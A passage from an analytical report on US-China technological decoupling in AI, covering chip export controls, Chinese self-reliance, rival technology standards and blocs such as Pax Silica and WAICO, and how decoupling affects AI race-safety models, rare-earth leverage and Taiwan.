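The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips that compute about as fast as an H100. A customer just below the threshold could repeat that run in about five months, but could not train models at anything close to the scale American companies now use for their best ones.

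A customer might try to spread its work over several data centres, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. Counting them together should catch a large training run, which needs many chips working together, but perhaps not a set of separate smaller jobs. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their operator starts to use them for a restricted customer. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

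The rule is only a partial ban. BIS will consider applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Its legal basis may be open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered such services all along. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

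### China's drive for self-reliance

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and launched its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. In 2024 it added a third round to the fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It has also responded to American controls with its own controls on rare earths, and suspended some of these controls under the truce agreed in Busan in October 2025.

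China has restricted purchases of chips that the United States was willing to sell. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and in May 2026 China banned imports of some Nvidia chips. These restrictions are consistent with the model by Clayton and colleagues, in which a government keeps out a better foreign product so that domestic companies will use and improve the alternative. They would make little sense if Beijing only wanted as much computing power as possible this year. Four years of changing American rules would also give Chinese planners good reason to put the chance of another cut-off above one-third.

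Chinese companies have made progress, though from a low base. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, without the ASML machines that other companies use for the most advanced chips. But making such chips in large numbers is harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The American company xAI had about that many Nvidia chips, most of them more powerful, at one site in Memphis.

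Some of Huawei's supply was not Chinese-made either. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, that ended up with Huawei. TSMC apparently believed it was supplying another customer. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks that chip factories must make, partly to prevent such cases. Estimates of Chinese output that count these dies overstate what China can produce alone.

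Nvidia's sales show a much larger change. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He was arguing for looser controls, so he had an interest in stressing the loss, and the figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The decline also reflects decisions by both governments. Still, Nvidia's lost sales give Chinese chipmakers customers who would once have chosen Nvidia.

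Smuggling is harder to measure. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is not far below the maximum that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Because the range is so wide, nobody can say with much confidence how many chips China has.

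### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to the American advantage over China in computing power, which estimates put at between five to one and sixteen to one. The controls explain only part of this advantage, because American companies have also spent much more on data centres and led in AI before 2022. But Chinese companies are willing to rent chips abroad and pay smugglers, which is good evidence that the controls leave them with less computing power than they want.

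The effect on AI models is less clear. By most estimates, Chinese models have remained only about six to eight months behind American ones, despite the much larger gap in computing power. They have kept up partly by learning from American models' outputs, and Chinese developers have also had a strong reason to use scarce chips efficiently. Without the controls, the gap between the models might have been smaller or much the same, and there is no comparable case without controls to show which.

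Critics argue that the controls will eventually destroy the US lead by speeding up Chinese substitution. The buyer example suggests that this depends on what the United States withholds. Withholding chips raises the expected loss from dependence, so it encourages China to build its own. Withholding chipmaking tools makes the substitute slower and more expensive to build, so it can delay China even if Beijing is determined. In the example, a buyer certain of being cut off would build a substitute that costs 40, but not if withholding tools raised the cost to 130. But China also wants chips for its military and to reduce its exposure to future threats, so it may pay more than the commercial loss would justify.

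An alternative is to keep China dependent by selling it weaker chips. In the example, this works if the weaker version removes most of the buyer's loss. Huang and other opponents of strict controls have made a version of this argument. China's import ban in 2026 is evidence against it, because Beijing chose the substitute even though the chips were on offer. But the offer may have come too late, after Chinese companies had spent years learning not to rely on American supplies.

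On present evidence, the controls have limited China's computing power for several years and strengthened its existing drive for self-reliance. Whether this benefits the United States overall depends mostly on timing. A delay of a few years could be decisive if the most important advances in AI happen during it. If they happen in the late 2030s, the United States might have given up a large market and its leverage over Chinese companies for an advantage that had disappeared by then.

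### What decoupling costs

Estimates of the cost of decoupling vary widely because economists assume different kinds of separation. Aiyar and colleagues (2023), in a paper for the International Monetary Fund, review estimates for a world that divides into rival blocs. The long-run cost of trade barriers alone ranges from 0.2 per cent of global output, if barriers are limited and adjustment is easy, to about 7 per cent, if barriers are severe and adjustment is costly. If the blocs also stop sharing technology, some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent of their output.

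The estimated losses from decoupling depend heavily on how ideas spread. Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, divide the world into an American and a Chinese bloc and assume that companies learn from the foreign products they buy. A country that loses access to advanced suppliers therefore pays more for its inputs and learns less. Losses reach 12 per cent in some regions and are largest in poorer ones, which have the most to learn. Without this kind of learning, the losses in the model are much smaller.

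These estimates cover separation across whole economies, which goes far beyond restrictions on AI chips. Studies of the actual controls find narrower costs. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that American suppliers affected by export controls lost $130 billion in stock-market value, and that their profits, employment and the bank lending to them fell. This figure cannot be compared directly with percentages of GDP, because it measures a fall in share prices rather than an annual loss of output.

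The estimates also leave out much of what governments hope to gain. In a model of trade, a substitute that is never needed looks like pure waste, as insurance does in a year without a fire. In the example of the single buyer, spending 40 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing 120 is worthwhile, but an economist who counted only the 40 would call it a loss. Separation is clearly wasteful only when two countries each spend the 40 to protect themselves from threats that neither had planned to make.

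## Rival standards and the choices of third countries

Two technology stacks can grow apart even when no government restricts trade between them. One reason is the network effect, which makes a product such as a messaging app more valuable to each user as more people use it. AI chips have a less direct network effect, in which programmers write software for the most common chips and that software attracts more buyers.

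Users who change products also face switching costs, such as the cost of rewriting programs and retraining staff. Network effects can cause tipping, in which a small lead grows until nearly everyone uses the same product. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a product they wouldn't choose if starting afresh.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled a market in which buyers pay more for a product if they expect many others to buy it. In equilibrium, these expectations prove correct, so the same two products can end up with very different market shares depending only on what buyers expected. Katz and Shapiro also found that companies with small networks tend to want compatibility, while those with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it because it lets a rival's customers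 benefit from their network.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) why users might stay with an old standard. If two companies each know that the other prefers the new one, both switch. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, a company that only mildly favours the new standard will follow the other but won't go first, so two such companies can both keep the old standard even though both would gain by switching.

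In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, chance also matters, because adopters choose between two technologies one at a time, in random order. Half of them prefer the first technology and half the second, but each also values a technology more when more people have already adopted it. Suppose an adopter's own preference is worth 3 and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once one technology is more than three adopters ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so its lead keeps growing. If adopters keep arriving, one technology is certain to gain such a lead eventually, and it may be the worse one.

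Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, is poor evidence of lock-in to an inferior product. The owner of a much better technology can also pay people to switch. A government can do the same with cheap loans or free training, so lock-in depends partly on how much a rival is willing to spend.

### Ten countries and two stacks

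Suppose ten countries choose between an American and a Chinese stack. Each gains 1 for every other country on its stack, and 3 for using the stack of the power it relies on for security. Five countries rely on the United States and five on China. (The numbers are invented.)

If each country uses its security partner's stack, it gets 4 from the other countries in its group and 3 from the partnership, or 7 in total. A country that switched alone would get only 5, so the split is stable. If all ten countries used the same stack, the five whose partner supplied it would get 12 each and the others 9 each. Every country would be better off, and their combined total would rise from 70 to 105.

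At least four countries would have to switch together to gain from it, because three would get 7 each, the same as before. But the United States could start the switch with a fairly small, temporary subsidy. If it persuaded two of China's partners to move, each of the remaining three would get 5 by staying and 7 by following. The first two would get 6 each until the others moved, so a subsidy of a little over 1 each would be enough to persuade them. China could use the same tactic.

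The order in which countries choose also matters. If the ten countries chose one after another in random order, as in Arthur's model, one stack would gain a large enough lead that all the remaining countries would choose it in about 8 per cent of possible orders. With ten partners on each side instead of five, the figure would be about 42 per cent, because a large lead would have more chances to develop.

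Links between the stacks can greatly reduce the losses from a split. Such links might include software that runs on both makes of chip, or an agreement to accept each other's safety tests. If they preserve a share θ of the benefit from the five countries on the other stack, each country gets 7 + 5θ. The total is 70 + 50θ, which exceeds 105 if θ is above 70 per cent. The countries then keep most of the benefits of a shared network without giving up their security partner's stack.

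Some countries would not want such links. A country that would have to abandon its own stack gets 9 from a shared one, so it prefers a linked split once θ is above 40 per cent. A country whose stack would win gets 12 from a shared stack, and a linked split would give it as much only if the links were perfect. Countries that expect their own stack to win therefore have the same reason to resist compatibility as the large companies in Katz and Shapiro's model.

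### When each side prefers its own standard

So far each country has chosen separately. If each group of five chooses together, the payoffs per country, with an American partner's first, are:

| | China's partners use the American stack | China's partners use the Chinese stack |
|---|---|---|
| **America's partners use the American stack** | 12, 9 | 7, 7 |
| **America's partners use the Chinese stack** | 4, 4 | 9, 12 |

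Economists call this coordination game the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to go out together but prefer different events. Both shared stacks are Nash equilibria, but the split is not, because either group would go from 7 to 9 by switching to the other's stack. Unlike in a trust game, reassurance is not enough, because the two groups disagree about which shared outcome is best.

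A split can still last for years while each group waits for the other to give way. During the split, a country gets 2 a year less than it would if its own group gave way. If the other group gives way instead, the country gets 12 a year, which is 3 more than if its own group had done so. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that extra 3 a year is worth about 30 today, so waiting is worthwhile if there is at least about a 7 per cent chance each year that the other group will give way. If the security benefit were more than 5 instead of 3, neither group would give way even if it knew that the other never would.

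In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compared negotiation in a standards committee with a market in which companies adopt a standard on their own and hope that others follow. Committees were slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and they performed better on balance. They did better still if members could also act alone while talks continued.

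China's experience with wireless standards shows how hard it is to spread a national standard abroad. In 2003 it announced that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. It suspended the requirement in 2004 under American pressure, and members of the International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI in 2006. China also had its own standard for third-generation mobile phones, which its largest operator used but hardly any other country adopted. Chinese companies had far more success abroad when they helped write the shared standards for later generations.

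Countries that use the same technical standard do not always buy from the same suppliers. The United States and several of its allies excluded Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, although it follows the same international standard as competing equipment.

### Which layers lock users in

Switching is hardest near the bottom of the AI stack. Programmers run code on Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software the company released in 2007, and they have been building tools for it ever since. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make its equivalent, CANN, open source so that outside programmers could improve it and adapt it to their needs. Katz and Shapiro would predict this move from the company with the smaller network.

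Many AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a set of programming tools that works with both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. This makes switching easier, but large training runs still depend on software tuned to one make of chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's, while still using Huawei's to run the model. A country that only wants to run existing models may therefore find it easier to change chips than one that wants to train its own.

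American export controls also weaken CUDA's network effect inside China. Chinese programmers who cannot count on buying Nvidia's chips have more reason to write software for Huawei's, and more software makes Huawei's chips more useful to other buyers, including those abroad.

Open-weight models are much easier to replace. Users can compare them and switch later, though a company that has adapted its products to one model will need to do some work to change. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of recent downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, a slightly larger share than American developers.

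The opinion newsletter *Two Symphonies, One World*, by foreignaffairsinfo, argues that China gains power by giving models away because it then owns the ecosystem that grows up around them. A poor country has an economic reason to choose a free Chinese model it can modify over an expensive American one. But "owning the ecosystem" overstates what a developer gains, since the developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and many of them run Chinese models on Nvidia's chips. The developer can still influence how the model answers political questions, and users may get used to its products and want the next version.

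Singapore shows how a country can combine the two stacks. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Yet in November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were based on models from Meta and Google.

Cloud services give suppliers far more power than downloaded models do, because customers need continuing access. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, although India had not. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Customers can protect themselves by keeping copies of their data and using a second provider, but they then have to pay for both.

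The United States and China still take part in many of the same formal standards bodies. Experts from both countries work in the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, where each participating country has one vote. Both countries also belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. These bodies' standards are voluntary, but governments often refer to them in laws and contracts. Companies create shared standards too. Alibaba and Tencent support the Model Context Protocol, which the American company Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. Links of this kind make a split between stacks less costly.

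China now puts more effort into the rules and institutions around AI. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) describes a shift in its diplomacy from infrastructure and the associated technical standards towards global norms. According to India's World, China is calculating that countries will increasingly negotiate AI rules in international bodies where developing countries have a majority.

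### Pax Silica

Pax Silica aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the initiative's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories. A separate statement on access to AI and its use had 35, though some countries may have signed both.

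The Tribune reported at the launch of Pax Silica that the American government said it was "not about isolating others". But Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes its purpose as reducing the world's dependence on China. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions another interpretation, that it is a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

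Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five, on topics including supply chains, security and the use of AI in important industries. One stated aim is to stop unauthorised technology transfer (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

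These obligations are fairly weak. The signatories stress the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules on what to protect and from whom. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, notes that Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, unlike the treaty that created NATO. The working groups could still lead to stricter common rules, since governments that agree on which technologies are sensitive have less to negotiate when they want to restrict them.

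Joining an AI pact can also provoke opposition at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica and a proposed technology hub there about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has a firmer legal form. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance in AI.

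Waico's founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Vietnam, Iran and others signed later in July. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (第一财经). No G7 or EU country was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

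RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The published aims concern cooperation and access, and neither the ministry's summary nor RCC's list includes a requirement to buy Chinese technology or avoid American products.

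WAICO could still favour Chinese technology without such a rule. CEIAS, a research institute, argues that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building lasting networks. Officials trained on Chinese systems may find them easier to buy and regulate, and may then support Chinese proposals in ISO or the United Nations. This prediction is reasonable, but WAICO is only a few months old and has had little time to influence purchases.

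Pax Silica mainly concerns the supply of AI and the security of its inputs, while WAICO deals more with access, standards and governance. A country can therefore belong to both without obvious contradiction, and Kazakhstan does, according to The Standard. The European Commission has signed up to Pax Silica on the EU's behalf, and China has since invited the EU to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. China's ambassador in Washington has also invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

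### Will third countries have to choose?

Many governments say they want AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI systems, data and infrastructure that their country relies on. Pakistan has committed $1 billion by 2030 to domestic computing infrastructure and research, and has joined a Chinese-backed initiative on sovereign AI (Ijaz, 2026, *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member*). Israel, a member of Pax Silica, prefers what it calls "Collaborative Sovereignty". The head of its National AI Directorate argues that technological sovereignty depends on deep alliances (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*).

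Few countries could build a whole AI stack. For most, a realistic form of sovereignty is the ability to change suppliers, which is a reason to hedge by using both stacks. Suppose the example included an eleventh country that relied on neither power for its security. One stack would give it a benefit of 5, and both would give it 10 minus the cost of running a second system, so it would use both if the second system cost less than 5. If links between the stacks preserved 70 per cent of the benefit from the other stack, one stack would give it 8.5, and it would add the second only if that cost less than 1.5.

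The model by Clayton and colleagues implies that hedging also gives a country bargaining power. If Chinese chips would serve a country nearly as well as American ones, the United States has less to threaten it with, even if the country never buys the Chinese chips.

Either power can stop a country from using both technology stacks by refusing to supply anyone who uses the other's products. Such an ultimatum works only for the power with the more valuable stack. If the American stack were worth 8 to a country and the Chinese stack 5, the country would drop the Chinese stack whichever power issued the ultimatum. This may be one reason why China has stressed openness and welcomed countries that also work with the United States. It might become less welcoming if its stack became the more valuable one.

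American pressure has already affected data centres. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would be the first to use Huawei's AI chips on a national scale, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The American export rules of November 2026 give Washington further influence over data centres in several third countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

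China has less computing power to offer while its own companies are short of advanced chips. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can provide models at little extra cost, but to provide much computing power it would have to take chips from its own developers.

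Some governments still work with both sides. The Standard reports that Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, and that Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Pax Silica's members also depend on China for materials. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals in an International Energy Agency analysis that the newspaper cites.

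Third countries will probably have to choose between the United States and China for their largest data centres, but for now most can use both sides' models and take part in both groups. That could change if Washington attached conditions on Chinese models or cloud services to its chip licences, or if Huawei began exporting large numbers of competitive chips. Huawei's exports would give countries an alternative to Nvidia, but they would also give the United States more reason to demand that countries choose.

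## How decoupling changes the race

Decoupling changes the inputs to the race models: how far ahead the leader is, what winning is worth, what each side knows, what computing power costs, and how well inspectors could check an agreement. Each of these changes can make the race safer or more dangerous.

### The gap and the prize

The United States restricts chip exports partly to extend its AI lead over China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates how much the November 2026 rule on rented computing power could add to that lead. Rented foreign data centres provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what Chinese developers can use to train their best models. For every ten percentage points of the rented supply that the rule actually stops, China would fall a little over a month further behind in computing power for such training by the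 end of 2028. The lag in finished models would probably grow by less, because Chinese developers can still learn from American ones.

Whether a wider gap helps depends on what the two states would have done without it. Suppose that controls widen the gap in the model by Roussel and colleagues from 0.1 to 0.3, with the values used earlier (W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15 per cent risk if a racing state wins). The table shows the outcome and the overall risk of catastrophe for two values of C, the cost of a catastrophe.

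| C | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both race: 15% | Leader pauses, laggard races: 2.7% |
| 3.5 | Both pause if they trust each other: 0%; otherwise both race: 15% | Leader pauses, laggard races: 2.7% |

If C is 2, the wider gap lets the leader slow down. If C is 3.5, the wider gap rules out a joint pause, because it cuts the laggard's chance of winning under a pause from 27 to 5 per cent. The 2.7 per cent figure may also be too low, since it is based on the assumption that falling further behind does not make the laggard more careless. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard that expects to lose may deploy a system it barely understands.

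Decoupling can raise the winner's advantage by cutting the loser off from the winner's technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe victory is worth 100 and a safe defeat is worth 70 if the loser can buy the winner's AI services and 40 if it can't. The winner's advantage is then 30 with trade and 60 without. But the loser gets 70 only if the winner sells on ordinary terms. As Clayton and colleagues show, a dominant supplier can demand nearly everything a customer gains from access, which would leave the loser with little more than 40 even if trade continued. A country with a good technology stack of its own would be harder to exploit, and would therefore lose less by coming second.

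### What each side can see and check

An American chip sold abroad leaves a record of who bought it. The November rule adds to these records. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that suppliers must presume a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. Officials could use similar checks to count the chips available for large training runs under an agreement. If China made all its own chips, Washington would lose this source of information.

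Estimates of China's computing power are already rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing power made up more than a third of China's total. In November, using a new model, it lowered the estimate to about a fifth. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that close and hostile rivals may take more risks when they know they are evenly matched, so having less information is not always more dangerous. But less information would leave more room for mistakes like the missile gap.

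Decoupling could make some kinds of verification more acceptable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing might accept monitoring hardware more readily in chips made by Chinese companies, but Washington would have to be sure that the hardware worked and that no Chinese factory was making chips without it.

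### The price of computing power

Export controls make computing power more expensive for the laggard. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how such price changes affect safety. In its model, a supplier with market power sets the price and wants to reduce the risk of disaster. The players are competing developers, which this section treats as two countries.

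Each country buys computing power at price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the country is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. θ is the trade-off between safety and performance, and a positive θ means that more powerful systems are harder to make safe. The country avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and its chance of winning is its share of the two countries' total performance. A safe winner gets 1, a safe loser gets 0, and each country loses d in a disaster.

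Suppose a country doubles both kinds of spending. Performance rises by a factor of 2^β, which lowers safety by a factor of 2^(θβ), while the extra safety work raises safety by a factor of 2^α. Overall, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so more computing power makes the country less safe if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that, for two identical countries, a higher price makes the race safer under the same condition.

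The next table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibrium conditions with α and β at 0.5, A at 10, and B, d and the starting price at 1. Either country can cause a disaster. Only comparisons along a row are meaningful, because θ also affects the starting level of safety.

| θ | Both pay the starting price | Both pay four times as much | Only the laggard pays four times as much |
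|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 9% | 10% |

With θ at 0.5, raising only the laggard's price backfires. The laggard can afford less safety, so its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 86 to 82 per cent, while the leader's rises by only one point. With θ at 1.5, both countries become safer, because the laggard builds a less powerful system and the leader faces less competition. The effects are modest even though the price quadruples.

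A supplier could instead subsidise one country. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured country can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. In one example, one country is twice as productive as the other at creating performance, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power for one of them. If the trade-off is strong, subsidising neither country is safest, and subsidising the more productive one is safer than subsidising the other.

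Favouring the country that cares more about safety is not a reliable rule either. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster, and one country is far too optimistic about how easy safety is, the supplier should subsidise the other country, but this advice can be wrong if the two disagree only somewhat. If they differ in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less worried country, which would otherwise sacrifice more safety to keep up.

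These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The prize is fixed, so a country with cheap computing power has no reason to build a more powerful system once it is sure of winning, though real governments would value the extra power. Computing power is the only input. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims numerically at selected values instead of proving them. The most important quantity, θ, is largely unknown. They cite one study in which helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improved similarly with size, which suggests a mild trade-off, but systems that could escape human control may be quite different.

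The United States also isn't a neutral supplier trying only to reduce risk, and its market power is limited. If Huawei could provide equivalent computing power at three times the American price, no American policy could make China pay more than that.

### Rare earths and the Busan truce

One argument against decoupling is that countries restrain themselves when they depend on each other. GZERO Media argues that economic interdependence makes a new cold war over AI unlikely. The trade war of 2025 tested this idea, because the United States and China each tried to use the other's dependence as leverage.

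China's main leverage was rare earths, a group of metals used in the powerful magnets inside motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal chipmakers use. The United States could withhold advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to its market.

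In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually to more than 140 per cent. That month China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and in October it announced much wider controls. The United States had meanwhile introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on American blacklists, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Wire China reported that the rule would have affected thousands of Chinese companies.

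Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States lowered its tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China suspended its October controls and its separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. But China kept its April licensing system, and by May 2026 the White House had dropped the claim, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*.

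The licences let China favour some customers over others. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that after Busan, China shipped more rare-earth magnets to the world than in the same months of any of the previous four years, but fewer to the United States. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reports that magnet deliveries to the United States in 2026 were 20 per cent below their 2022–2024 average. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that the price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, while the price inside China stayed steady.

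The United States held back too. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in that American journal, notes that Washington kept its new tariffs at 12.5 per cent, below the agreed limit of 20, and added no Chinese company to its main export blacklist for more than a year. Washington then introduced the rule on rented computing power. China called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua (2026), but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans the next day for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The rest of the truce runs only until 10 January.

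Dependence clearly affected what both governments did. The Wire China (2025) reports that China's curbs forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. But each side also had political reasons to want calm, including the American midterm elections and China's leadership congress in 2027. The truce covered trade and set no limit on how fast either country could develop AI. Washington's later decision to allow some advanced chip sales gave Chinese developers a way to develop AI faster.

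Restraint of this kind may also be temporary. Suppose a new export control is worth 10 to the United States, but Chinese retaliation would do 15 in damage, so the United States holds back. Once new mines and refineries halve the damage to 7.5, it imposes the control. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, argues that China's leverage is already fading as the United States and its allies build processing plants. A government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early, much like the declining state in Powell's model of war. However, CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* predicts that a new supply chain will take years to build, so China has some time before its leverage disappears.

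### Taiwan's chips as shield or target

In 2019 Taiwan had about 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. Most of the American lead in computing power therefore depends on factories about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

Craig Addison argued in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield* that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. A war would stop production, hurting China and everyone else, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. China would also gain little by capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad.

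However, China could gain from an attack without running the factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwan supplies the United States with 10 units of computing power a year and China with 8. Stopping production would narrow the gap in new supply by 2 units. If export controls had already cut China's supply to 2 units, stopping production would narrow the gap by 8. Decoupling therefore weakens the shield, particularly if Beijing fears that the United States is close to a decisive strategic advantage. Decoupling has already begun. ChinaTalk cites a report that TSMC and Samsung paused shipments to several Chinese companies after the November rule.

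TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and plans to invest $165 billion there. As production moves out of Taiwan, China would gain less from attacking the island, but the United States would also have one less reason to defend it. In their 2021 article *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories on the island if China invaded. The threat would deter China if it wanted the chips for itself, but not if it wanted to deny them to the United States.

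Both arguments are easy to exaggerate. China would lose far more than chips in a war, and its claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC. American dependence hasn't guaranteed firm support for Taiwan. The article summarised by Minval Politika reports that since Busan the United States has held back arms sales to Taiwan and cast doubt on whether it would help the island in a crisis.

### Do controls buy time for safety?

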